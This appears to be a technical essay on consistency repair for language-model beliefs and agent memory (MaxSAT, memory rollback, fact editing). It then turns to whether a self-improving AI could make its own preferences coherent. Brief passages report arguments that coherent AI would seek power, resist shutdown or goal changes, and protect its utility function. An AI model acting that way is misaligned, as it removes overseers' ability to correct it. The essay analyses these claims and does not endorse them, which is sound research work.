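*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) presents ConCoRD, which pairs a language model with a second model that predicts whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In one illustration, the first model's top answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The second model marks the two answers as contradictory, and the best overall choice becomes Tbilisi for Georgia and Kabul for Afghanistan.

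ConCoRD derives its weights from probabilities. Choosing an answer with probability p multiplies an assignment's score by p/(1 − p), and violating a relation to which the second model assigns confidence q multiplies it by 1 − q. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so finding the highest-scoring assignment is a MaxSAT problem. The penalty for violating a relation is log 10 at confidence 0.9 and twice that at 0.99. A setting tuned on separate questions determines how much the answers count relative to the relations.

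*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) prompts GPT-3 with "true, because" and "false, because" to generate explanations for both sides of a statement. Each explanation becomes a new statement to examine. For example, the explanation that Captain Kirk is not part of Star Wars because he is a character in Star Trek gives the constraint "if Kirk is a character in Star Trek, he is not part of Star Wars". A branch ends when the model gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation, which suggests that its answer is stable. The tree has at most 18 explanations.

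*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system that builds a larger network of statements and rules for each multiple-choice question. REFLEX uses a model called Entailer to generate premises that would imply each answer, then premises that would imply those, for up to five levels. It also adds the negation of every statement. Entailer then gives each statement and rule a confidence score, and the MaxSAT solver RC2 removes the conflicts by overriding the scores with the smallest total weight, which often means rejecting a rule.

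| System and test | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank, animals and plants | 72.5% | 96.0% | 69.3 (F1) | 85.8 (F1) |
| ConCoRD, same subject, larger model | 87.1% | 94.7% | 85.5 (F1) | 93.1 (F1) |
| Maieutic Prompting, Com2Sense | not reported | not reported | 58.1% | 72.5% |
| Maieutic Prompting, CREAK | not reported | not reported | 60.3% | 85.2% |
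| REFLEX, EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| REFLEX, OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| REFLEX, QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Consistency here is the share of applicable rules that the beliefs obey. F1 combines the share of true statements that the system accepts with the share of accepted statements that are true.

Two of the accuracy gains look larger than they should. In BeliefBank, people labelled only some of the statements as true or false, and the researchers derived the rest using the same rules they gave the solver. Making the answers obey those rules therefore brings them closer to the labels almost automatically. For Maieutic Prompting, the "before" column shows GPT-3's accuracy without explanations. Another method that generates explanations but uses no solver reached 75.4% on CREAK, so the tree and the solver together account for about ten points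 of the 25-point gain.

REFLEX has neither problem. It removed most of the inconsistency, but its accuracy hardly changed, and the beliefs it changed were about as likely to produce a wrong answer as a right one.

### Did the solver or the constraints limit the result?

Building the constraints took much longer than solving them, at least for formulas with several hundred statements. REFLEX solved each question's MaxSAT problem in less than a millisecond. Building the network took about two seconds per call to the language model. The total was about ten seconds per question with as many calls as possible in parallel, and several minutes with the calls made one after another. ConCoRD's average solving times were under 4 milliseconds per question for the animals and plants, under 1 millisecond for questions about images, and under 20 milliseconds for questions from web searches. In the ConCoRD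 experiments, Mitchell and colleagues found only one batch that the solver couldn't handle efficiently, and they set a time limit because of it.

Changing the constraints but not the solver clearly affected the results. With the larger Macaw model, ConCoRD reached an F1 of 93.1 using the relations it had extracted and 90.5 using BeliefBank's handmade rules. This is surprising because the handmade rules had helped to define the correct answers. When Jung and colleagues took the relations from GPT-3's probabilities instead of a separate model that compares sentences, accuracy on Com2Sense fell from 72.5% to 65.6%.

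Even the better constraints led to many harmful repairs. On the test about animals and plants, ConCoRD changed 723 answers from wrong to right and 277 from right to wrong. Just under 30% of its changes on the other two tests were harmful too.

In a sample of 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, Kassner and colleagues found a missing rule in about 30% of cases and an uncorrected false belief in another 30%. Wrong rules, ambiguous statements and questions with several valid answers each accounted for about 10%. In one case the system concluded that a human can't survive the loss of a lung, because no rule mentioned that people have two. In another, the model combined "some people don't mind not moving for an hour" with "breathing is a kind of movement" and inferred that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour. A better solver would not have corrected either mistake, since the solver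 had already found the optimal repair of the formula it received.

These tests are weak evidence of how the solvers would perform on all of an agent's beliefs at once. BeliefBank's rules connect only statements about the same animal or plant, so its formula splits into 85 independent parts with about 150 statements each. REFLEX starts over with each question. The language models were also far weaker than those of 2026. A stronger model should produce better constraints, but it could also produce many more.

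### Contradictions across related questions

None of the four 2026 systems in the rest of this section uses a MaxSAT solver or an MCS extractor, though the first comes closest. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) gave language models a set of facts and rules, such as a meeting schedule, followed by about five related questions. Each question required the model to label a statement as entailed, contradicted or unknown.

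After each answer, the language model translates its commitments into logic, and a solver checks whether all the commitments so far are consistent with each other and with the facts. If they aren't, the solver returns a core. The model uses this core to propose a repair, which may change the latest answer, weaken it, or withdraw an earlier one. The system accepts the proposal only if the solver finds the result consistent. After two failed attempts, it drops the new commitment and answers "unknown". The system favors repairs that withdraw the fewest earlier answers, but it compares only those the model proposes, so the chosen repair may not be minimal.

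| DeepSeek-R1 with | Consistent sets of answers | Correct answers | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 56% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Written-out reasoning | 60% | 84% | 1.16 |
| Majority vote over 20 samples | 63% | 86% | 2.75 |
| Solver check only | 88% | 82% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 94% | 85% | 1.55 |

Voting gave slightly more correct answers but left more than a third of the sets inconsistent, because it treats each question separately. Averaged over five models, detecting conflicts and falling back on "unknown" raised the share of consistent sets from 52% to 84%. Letting the model try again raised it to 88%, and showing it the core, to 91%. Most of the improvement therefore came from detecting the contradiction and giving up an answer, and the choice of repair added less.

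In a second test, the solver check alone raised DeepSeek-R1's consistent sets from 62% to 92%, while "unknown" answers rose only from 18% to 19%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if each newly consistent set of about five answers had at least one answer changed to "unknown", the share of "unknown" answers should have risen by about six points.

About 93% of the translations into logic that people checked were right. If errors are independent, nearly a third of sets with five questions contain at least one wrong translation. Salla and colleagues report that all the errors they found led to an "unknown" answer rather than a false verdict of consistency. The method also needs the facts in logical form. When the facts are available in that form, a solver could usually answer the questions directly, so the harder case is an agent whose background knowledge nobody has formalised.

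### Memory repair as a minimum cut

An agent that works over weeks stores summaries, cached results and reusable procedures, many of them derived from earlier records. When a user deletes or corrects a record, everything derived from it may be out of date. *MemoRepair* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) deals with this in four steps.

1. It follows the recorded dependencies and withdraws everything that came from the invalid record.
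2. For each withdrawn item, it works out whether the agent could rebuild it from what is still valid, and at what cost.
3. It selects which items to rebuild. An item may depend on others, in which case those must be rebuilt too.
4. It rebuilds them and returns each one to service only if it passes a set of tests.

The third step is an optimisation problem. Each item i has a value $w_i$ and a cost $c_i$, and a fixed number λ sets how much cost matters relative to value. The program selects the items that maximise the sum of $w_i - \lambda c_i$, and it can select an item only if it also selects all of that item's prerequisites.

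Suppose a stored procedure b has a net value of +3 and needs a cached result a, which has a net value of −2. As a MaxSAT problem, the dependency is the hard clause (not b or a), and the soft clauses are (b) with weight 3 and (not a) with weight 2. The repair that drops the least weight removes (not a), so the agent rebuilds both items and gains 1.

The earlier problem of choosing a team, in which each hard clause forbade a pair, was NP-hard. Here every hard clause is an implication from one item to another, and such problems can be solved in polynomial time by finding a minimum cut in a network of pipes. A pipe of capacity 3 runs from the source to b, one of unlimited capacity runs from b to a, and one of capacity 2 runs from a to the sink. A minimum cut separates the source from the sink by removing pipes with the least total capacity, which here means removing the pipe of capacity 2. The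 items still connected to the source, b and a, are the ones to rebuild. Fast algorithms for minimum cuts have existed for decades.

The problem MemoRepair solves is easy partly because the user's deletion or correction has already established which of two conflicting records is wrong. Zhao and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only for a fixed λ. A strict limit on the total cost turns the selection into a form of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

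On two agent benchmarks, six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of the affected items in use after a change. MemoRepair left none in use, and its first step guarantees this if the recorded dependencies are complete. It rebuilt 91% to 94% as many items as a policy that attempts every possible repair, at 57% to 76% of the cost. A greedy selection rebuilt fewer items at a higher cost.

However, most withdrawn memory was never replaced. Even the policy that tried everything rebuilt only 25% to 49% of the repairable items on the first benchmark and 6% to 36% on the second. In the worst case, the agent had to delete records, and most items could not be rebuilt without them.

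The result also depends heavily on complete records of which items were derived from which, because a single missing link can hide everything further down the chain. Removing 1% of the dependency links at random left 17.7% of the affected items in use, and removing 5% left 61.8%.

Some of an agent's skills may also be stored in a model's weights, which don't change when a file is withdrawn. In a test with such skills, the agent needed both MemoRepair and retraining. MemoRepair alone removed the outdated files but suppressed only 12.5% of the material the model was supposed to forget, while retraining alone suppressed 85.7% but left most of the outdated files in use.

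### Rolling back a faulty memory

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rollback method for use after a bad memory has already led to a wrong answer. The method records which memories, claims, plans and tool results each step relied on. Given the faulty memory, it traces everything that depends on that memory, keeps each step that also has an independent source, and repeats only the affected steps that lead to the final answer.

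They tested it with GPT-4o on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support. The faulty memories contained false data, were out of date, belonged to another user, or had become distorted in a summary. They mainly compared it with a language-model judge that reads the record of the failed run and decides what to fix. A repair counts as a recovery if the new answer is correct. A fault recurs if the agent, using its repaired memory, gets the same question wrong again.

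| Method | Recovered | Of these, recurred | Recovered and stayed fixed, of 150 | Language-model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 49 | 4.0 |
| Language-model judge | 77.3% | 12.1% | 102 | 9.8 |
| Rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 94 | 5.7 |
| Rollback, repeating nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 117 | 24.0 |

The ranking changes in the fourth column, which is calculated from the previous two. Rollback corrected more answers than the judge did, but fewer of them stayed correct. Repeating nearly every step produced the most lasting repairs but used more than four times the resources of selective rollback. Outdated memories caused most of the problems, with a recurrence rate of 78.1%.

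The memory repair was also simpler than the method suggests. Of 143 derived memories that might have needed removal, 141 passed the check for an independent source, and the system removed none of the 143. In practice, it deleted the faulty memories it had been told about and repeated the steps that had produced them.

Rollback recovered 68% of 50 further cases, and the judge recovered 26%. These cases were adapted from another benchmark, and most contained several false memories. Only 5.9% of the recovered cases recurred. Which method does better therefore depends on the type of fault. All these figures come from single runs, and in every case the researchers told the system which memories were faulty. Wang and colleagues also note that rollback can't undo effects outside the agent, such as a purchase, unless the outside service allows it.

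### Which stale conclusions need repair

MemoRepair and rollback both start from everything that depends on the faulty record. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked how much of it has to change.

They first measured how much outdated conclusions reduced accuracy. In 50 simulated supply-chain episodes, an agent received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stored the conclusions it drew. Twenty steps after each wrong fact arrived, the right one replaced it. On 462 later questions, an agent with the corrected fact but also the old conclusion in memory answered 90.7% correctly (43 wrong answers). When the researchers removed the old conclusion, accuracy rose to 99.6% (two wrong answers). Replacing the old conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the conclusion's content caused the damage. The questions came from episodes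 in which such a conclusion was present, so the average loss over all of an agent's work would be smaller.

Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong after the correction. A conclusion can depend on a false fact and still be right. If the agent concluded "A or B" when it believed both, and A turns out to be false, the conclusion still holds because of B and needs no repair.

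Chae and colleagues asked a language model to record only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, these records covered about half of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact, but 95% to 100% of those that had become wrong. Random records with the same number of links covered about two thirds. With the model's records, the agent made 0.10 errors per episode at the end, compared with 0.04 with complete records and 0.94 without repair.

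They explain this with certificates, which are sets of facts that guarantee a conclusion whatever the other facts are. For "A or B", A alone is a certificate. The conclusion stands as long as nothing in its certificate changes. If something does change, the agent derives the conclusion again and records a new certificate. An ATMS stores every minimal set of assumptions that supports a statement, which is why its labels can grow so long. The agent here needs only one set per conclusion because it can redo the reasoning when that set fails.

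Their proof assumes that the agent reasons correctly, that each record contains a certificate, and that the agent consults all the relevant facts when it rederives a conclusion, including those it left out of the record. The first two assumptions nearly always held in the simulation, where the rules were short logical formulas written by the researchers. A person's notes or an agent's plans rarely come with such rules.

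This work also exposes a weakness in the rollback method's check for independent sources, which keeps any step with at least one unaffected source. The check works when either A or B alone is enough to support a step. But if the step needs both and A turns out to be false, the check wrongly keeps the step because B is unaffected.

The savings depend on having spare support. On a public benchmark, each answer requires every link in a chain of lookups, such as finding a person's employer and then the employer's headquarters. The language model's records came within two percentage points of complete ones on this benchmark, but nearly everything that depended on a changed fact had to be repaired.

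## Does the industrial record predict easy self-repair for AI agents?

The industrial record gives good reason to expect that an AI agent could, with little computation, make an explicit list of beliefs or preferences consistent. It is much weaker evidence about beliefs stored in a neural network's weights, and it gives almost no reason to expect that the repaired beliefs would be true.

### Why the cost of coherence matters

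Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that a self-improving AI will look for weaknesses in its own design. His simplest example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person could drive in circles forever, using time and energy without ending up anywhere better. An AI that examined itself would have an incentive to remove such irrationalities, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

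Omohundro expects this process to produce an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent gives every outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by how probable it thinks each outcome is. Beliefs and preferences that fit this pattern are called coherent. *There are no coherence theorems*, which challenges the argument, reports that people usually infer that such agents would tend to seek power and resources and to resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals.

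Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives a more everyday example. An assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for roughly what $5 would have bought. If the program prefers not to waste money, it has a reason to change the preferences that led to these choices. But Grace does not conclude that advanced AI will be coherent. The strength of the incentive depends on how hard the preferences are to change, and humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

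A common reply is that coherence requires too much computation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that most utility functions are intractable to maximise coherently, so an agent with limited resources must either approximate or follow the axioms of rationality and serve its original goals poorly. It concedes in a footnote that a proof of P = NP, or vast resources, could remove the problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the assumption of unbounded computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture.

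*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) makes this reply precise. An agent makes many choices at once, such as how much to invest in each of dozens of assets, and its computing time may grow at most polynomially with the length of the description of its options. If the choices are interchangeable, as income from different assets is, maximising expected utility is NP-hard unless the utility function is a sum of separate terms, one for each choice. To stay within the limit on computing time, an investor who cares about total income would have to ignore risk.

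Camara also proves that, for many goals, no tractable rule that obeys the axioms of expected utility can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible result. Some tractable rules that violate the axioms can guarantee at least half of it. An agent with limited computing power may therefore do better by staying incoherent. These two results assume that P differs from NP, or a somewhat stronger conjecture. A third theorem, for choices that are not interchangeable, assumed a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI and Anthropic have since refuted that version, so the theorem no longer supports its conclusion.

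### Does worst-case hardness settle the matter?

These hardness results, like those about MUSes, MCSes and MaxSAT, all concern the worst case. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen criticises the use of such results to argue that AI will be limited. Roughly, the argument is that most tasks that need intelligence belong to hard classes such as NP, and agents can solve such tasks only when they are small, so even a much better AI could solve only slightly larger ones.

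Gwern answers that complexity results mostly describe exact solutions to the worst instances of a fully general problem. An agent can often specialise, rely on typical instances being easier, accept an approximate answer or change the problem. In the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), for example, programs have found optimal routes through as many as 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the optimum.

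Gwern also points out that the conjectures behind hardness results may be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was false, although Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm offers no advantage at any practical size.

Complexity classes still give some indication of difficulty. Sorting is easy and simulating large quantum systems on ordinary computers is hard, as the theory predicts. The difficulty of approximately solving a typical instance is usually a better guide than the worst case, but it has to be measured for each kind of problem. Gwern accepts that establishing any limit on AI would require a much more detailed analysis linking the performance of algorithms to particular tasks.

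In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) regards the computation needed for coherence as a real but not decisive obstacle, because an agent could approximate coherence, or be coherent only in the situations it is likely to meet.

The success of SAT and MaxSAT solvers seems to support the optimistic side, but getting from there to easy self-repair takes three premises:

- an agent can write its inconsistencies as clauses;
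- the resulting formulas resemble the industrial ones that solvers handle well;
- solving such a formula repairs the agent.

### Can an agent write its inconsistencies as clauses?

Omohundro's example can be written as five clauses. Let m mean that the agent prefers Memphis to New York, y that it prefers New York to Chicago, and c that it prefers Chicago to Memphis. The agent's preferences are the soft clauses (m), (y) and (c), which form a cycle. The hard clause (not m or not y or not c) forbids this cycle, and the hard clause (m or y or c) forbids the reverse cycle. The three soft clauses together are a MUS, and each one alone is an MCS.

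Degrees of belief fit less well. Suppose an agent would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Someone can sell it both tickets for $1.10, and it will get back exactly $1 whether or not it rains. This conflict is most naturally written as an inequality between probabilities, and checking whether a set of probabilities for compound statements is consistent is NP-complete. Updating probabilities correctly on new evidence is NP-hard too. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) responds to this difficulty by showing that several approximate ways of updating are still better than not representing uncertainty at all, but an agent that uses them may still have slightly incoherent beliefs.

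The larger obstacle is that an agent may have no list of beliefs or preferences to translate. Grace suggests that an incoherent agent's preferences could be comparisons between pairs of things, which are easy to write as clauses. They could also be a table of situations and responses, or noisy feelings about options plus rules about when to ignore them. In the last two cases, someone has to work out what the preferences are before a solver can start. The systems described in the previous section, which extracted beliefs from language models by questioning them, often made mistakes at this stage, and a solver cannot detect that a rule is missing.

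An agent could avoid much of this work by storing its beliefs explicitly from the start. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives the example of a table in which each number should be the sum of the two before it. If three neighbouring entries are 3, 5 and 11, the agent can tell that something is wrong without looking at the rest of the table. An agent that recorded its conclusions with the rules connecting them could check itself the same way.

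In *SAT Solvers*, Lipton (2009) passes on the suggestion that practical formulas are easy to solve partly because hardware designers keep changing a design until the solver can verify it. An agent could similarly prefer ways of storing its beliefs that its solver can check.

That choice may make the beliefs less accurate. Thorstad (2021), in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, argues that agents with limited resources must choose between ways of thinking that favour coherence and ways that favour accuracy. Bales makes the related point that an agent whose preferences distinguish more situations can respond to them better but has more chances to contradict itself. So the premise is true of an agent with a well-kept database, but it is unclear how much of a capable agent's knowledge would fit into one.

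### How large is the formula for an agent's preferences?

Suppose an agent has compared every pair among n options and wants to turn the comparisons into a consistent ranking. Each pair needs one variable, which is true if the agent prefers the first option to the second, and one soft clause that records the current preference. Each group of three options needs two hard clauses to forbid the two possible circles, as with the three cities. Longer circles need no clauses of their own, because a complete set of comparisons that contains a long circle also contains a circle of three. The totals are therefore

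$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \text{ variables} \quad\text{and}\quad 2\binom{n}{3} \text{ hard clauses.}$$

| Options | Variables | Hard clauses | Other variables that share a clause with each variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 240 | 16 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 323,400 | 196 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 332,334,000 | 1,996 |

The formula for 100 options is small by industrial standards. The one for 1,000 is very large, but at four bytes per literal its hard clauses would take about 4 GB, which fits in an ordinary computer. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a 2012 study of automated planning in which a program solved a formula with 141.54 million clauses, a little under half as many as the 1,000-option formula has. Still, the formula grows with the cube of the number of options, which soon becomes a problem. A reader who commented on Lipton's post had tried a SAT solver on a problem with only a few hundred variables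 and found it impractical because the encoding also grew cubically.

The formula also lacks the loosely joined parts of many industrial formulas. Each pair of options shares a group with each remaining option, so the formula has no natural dividing point. An exact result by Daniel Harvey and David Wood implies that its treewidth for 100 options is 2,548, or 51% of the number of variables. The average upper bound was 32% for the application formulas that Zulkoski and colleagues measured.

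This does not make the SAT calls hard. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, unit propagation derives that it prefers A to C, so propagation alone finds any cycle among the preferences that are switched on. If there is no cycle, the solver can set the remaining comparisons in any way that propagation allows without reaching a conflict.

Finding one minimal repair is easy for the same reason. The agent can run a linear search over its 4,950 comparisons, and it doesn't need a SAT solver to check whether each one would complete a circle. But finding a repair that gives up the fewest comparisons is NP-hard, and its difficulty depends on how inconsistent the agent is.

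### How inconsistent would the agent be?

An agent might rank 100 options consistently, except that it prefers the last option to the first. This one comparison creates 98 circles of three, one for each option in between. If longer circles also count, any nonempty combination of those 98 options forms a circle with the first and last. That gives $2^{98} - 1$ circles, or about $3 \times 10^{29}$, and each is a MUS.

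There are too many of these conflicts to list, but the repair is easy because they all contain the wrong comparison. Two circles of three with different middle options share only that comparison, so finding both proves that no other single deletion can break them. The smallest repair for this agent deletes one clause, which is as small as the repairs in the best industrial cases.

If the agent instead made every comparison by tossing a coin, each group of three options would form a circle with probability 1/4. With 100 options, that gives about 40,000 circles of three on average. As the number of options grows, the share of comparisons that even the best repair must give up approaches one half. The resulting formula has little in common with those from software upgrades, because a core-guided solver would have to work through a very large number of overlapping cores to raise its lower bound.

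Current language models seem much closer to the first agent. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that circular preferences became rarer as models got larger, and that in the largest models fewer than 1% of the tested groups of three options were circular. At that rate, 100 options would contain fewer than about 1,600 circular groups of three. This is encouraging for self-repair, although answers to simple questions about pairs may be more consistent than the choices an agent makes during a long task.

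Adding hard clauses only when the agent violates them would help keep the formula small. The solver starts with the recorded preferences and no hard clauses. It looks for circles of three options, adds a clause forbidding each one it finds, computes an optimal repair for the clauses added so far, and repeats. When no circle is left, the ranking is optimal, for the same reason as with an implicit hitting set solver. The final check is quick because a complete set of comparisons is consistent exactly when no two options win the same number of comparisons.

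For the agent with one wrong comparison, the first round adds 98 clauses instead of 323,400, and the solver finishes in the second round. For 1,000 options with 1% of the groups circular, the first round would add about 1.7 million clauses instead of 332 million. For the coin-tossing agent with 1,000 options, it would still add about 42 million, and each repair could create new circular groups. Martin Grötschel, Michael Jünger and Gerhard Reinelt used the same idea in 1984 to rank sectors of an economy, with inequalities in place of clauses. Adding clauses in rounds saves memory, but the solver must still prove that no better repair exists, which remains NP-hard.

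An agent may not need that proof. It could rank its options by how many comparisons each one wins. Don Coppersmith, Lisa Fleischer and Atri Rudra proved in 2006 that this method discards at most five times as many comparisons as necessary. For the agent with one wrong comparison, it discards at most three. The ranking is always consistent, and for 1,000 options the method takes one pass through half a million comparisons.

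The agent could then discard the comparisons and keep only the ranking, which cannot contain a circle. It would need about ten comparisons to place a new option among 1,000 ranked ones, because each comparison halves the range of possible positions. A package manager is in a similar position, since it adds one item at a time to a system that was already consistent.

These methods require a list of options short enough to write down. Twenty yes-or-no decisions already give more than a million combinations and about 550 billion pairs of combinations. An agent facing such choices needs a compact rule for valuing them, and Camara's results apply to this situation. A good approximate repair of a list is still coherent, but an agent may have to violate the axioms to make many connected choices approximately well.

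### Would other beliefs resemble industrial formulas?

Besides preferences, an agent has factual beliefs, which could produce formulas of almost any structure. Beliefs about separate subjects might split into small independent parts, as they did in BeliefBank. But general beliefs about cause and effect or about whom to trust could connect nearly all of the agent's beliefs.

Formulas from engineering can also be hard, as the hardware circuits with exponentially growing solving times showed. Lipton also reports a complaint from the complexity theorist Paul Beame, who helped with the post, that nobody understands what makes a SAT solver fail and that tools that fail unpredictably are hard to use. Research since 2009 has explained some of these failures, but an agent still could not reliably predict whether a particular repair would take a second or never finish.

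The agent can partly address this by setting a time limit and keeping the best repair found by then, or by accepting any minimal repair, which needs relatively few SAT calls and is usually quick to find for industrial formulas. It can also leave unresolved any conflict that is unlikely to matter.

Bales argues that many inconsistencies are of this kind. To exploit an agent's circular preferences, someone has to know about them, want to exploit them and be able to offer the right trades. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have circular preferences too, yet they survive in competitive markets. An agent might therefore get most of the benefit of coherence by repairing only the conflicts that affect its current decisions, which would keep the formulas small.

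### Does solving the formula repair the agent?

A solver can make a set of beliefs or preferences consistent without improving it. Of the six possible rankings of the three cities, three give up one of the agent's preferences and three give up two, so three repairs tie for smallest. Eliezer Yudkowsky acknowledges this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where any consistent order of pizza toppings would stop the agent from paying to go in circles, and logic does not favour one of them. With k separate cycles of three, $3^k$ repairs tie for smallest.

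Any of these repairs will stop the agent from wasting money, but the agent may not see the change as an improvement. Bales considers an AI that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that is designing its successor. If it removes the preference for C over A, the successor will prefer A to C and may pay to exchange C for A. The original agent would see that as paying for something worse. Grace also doubts that there is always a right way to correct incoherent preferences, or that a truly incoherent agent should want to.

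Omohundro claims that AI systems will protect their utility functions from change. No utility function represents circular preferences, so an agent that has them would first have to decide which of the three preferences to protect, and Omohundro's claim does not settle that choice.

Another option is to leave the three cities unranked. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen on agents whose preferences have gaps. Such an agent can avoid being exploited by never accepting an offer worse than something it turned down earlier. It has to remember what it turned down, but it doesn't have to choose arbitrarily between repairs.

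The choice between repairs matters more for beliefs, because some beliefs are true and others are false. Suppose an agent's notes record that a meeting is on Tuesday, that all Tuesday meetings are in room 5, and that this meeting is in room 8. Deleting any one note restores consistency, but the notes don't show which one is wrong. Weights help only if they reflect how reliable each note is. In the REFLEX experiments, MaxSAT repairs removed most of the inconsistency but hardly changed accuracy.

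Unlike a package manager, however, an agent can look at the calendar. A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) then gives it a short list of things to check, which may be more useful than the lowest-weight repair. The solver's task would be easy in this case, and most of the effort of self-repair would go into gathering evidence. Where no evidence is available, the agent can mark all three notes as doubtful instead of deleting one.

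### Beliefs stored in network weights

Deleting a clause from a formula removes it completely and leaves the other clauses unchanged. A language model's knowledge is spread over its weights, so removing one fact may leave traces of it or alter other facts. The best-known method for changing single facts, published by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022, adjusts the weights of one layer so that the model will, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

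Such an edit often fails to carry over to related facts. If the tower is in Rome, it is also in Italy, but Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that edited models often did not draw conclusions of this kind. An edit meant to remove one inconsistency can therefore create several others. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights.

Later tests suggest that even the edits themselves are less reliable than they first appeared. In earlier evaluations, researchers had supplied the words of the correct answer while the model was producing it. When Wanli Yang and colleagues (2025) let the models answer on their own, the success rate was 38.5%, compared with the 96.8% reported before. The methods also broke down when the researchers made 1,000 edits one after another. An agent could easily change 1,000 beliefs stored in a database, but using these methods to make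 that many changes in its weights would damage the model.

Removing knowledge is no more dependable. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied methods meant to make a model forget certain material while preserving its other abilities. The models still retained about 21% of that material on average. When the researchers stored the weights with only four bits each, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%, which shows that much of the supposedly deleted knowledge had remained in the model. The models in these studies were small by the standards of 2026, and better methods may exist, but the record of SAT solvers gives no evidence about whether they do.

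An agent could keep the beliefs it expects to revise in an external memory and let that memory override the model. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because in the 2026 tests of MemoRepair, correcting the files had little effect on skills already trained into the weights. The agent could also train a successor on corrected data, although Bales finds it unclear whether we should expect AI systems to modify themselves to avoid exploitation. An easier safeguard is to check each planned action against the external memory and stop when the two conflict. The agent's actions could then be consistent with its recorded beliefs even if its weights were not, but only when the memory contains the relevant belief and the agent consults it.
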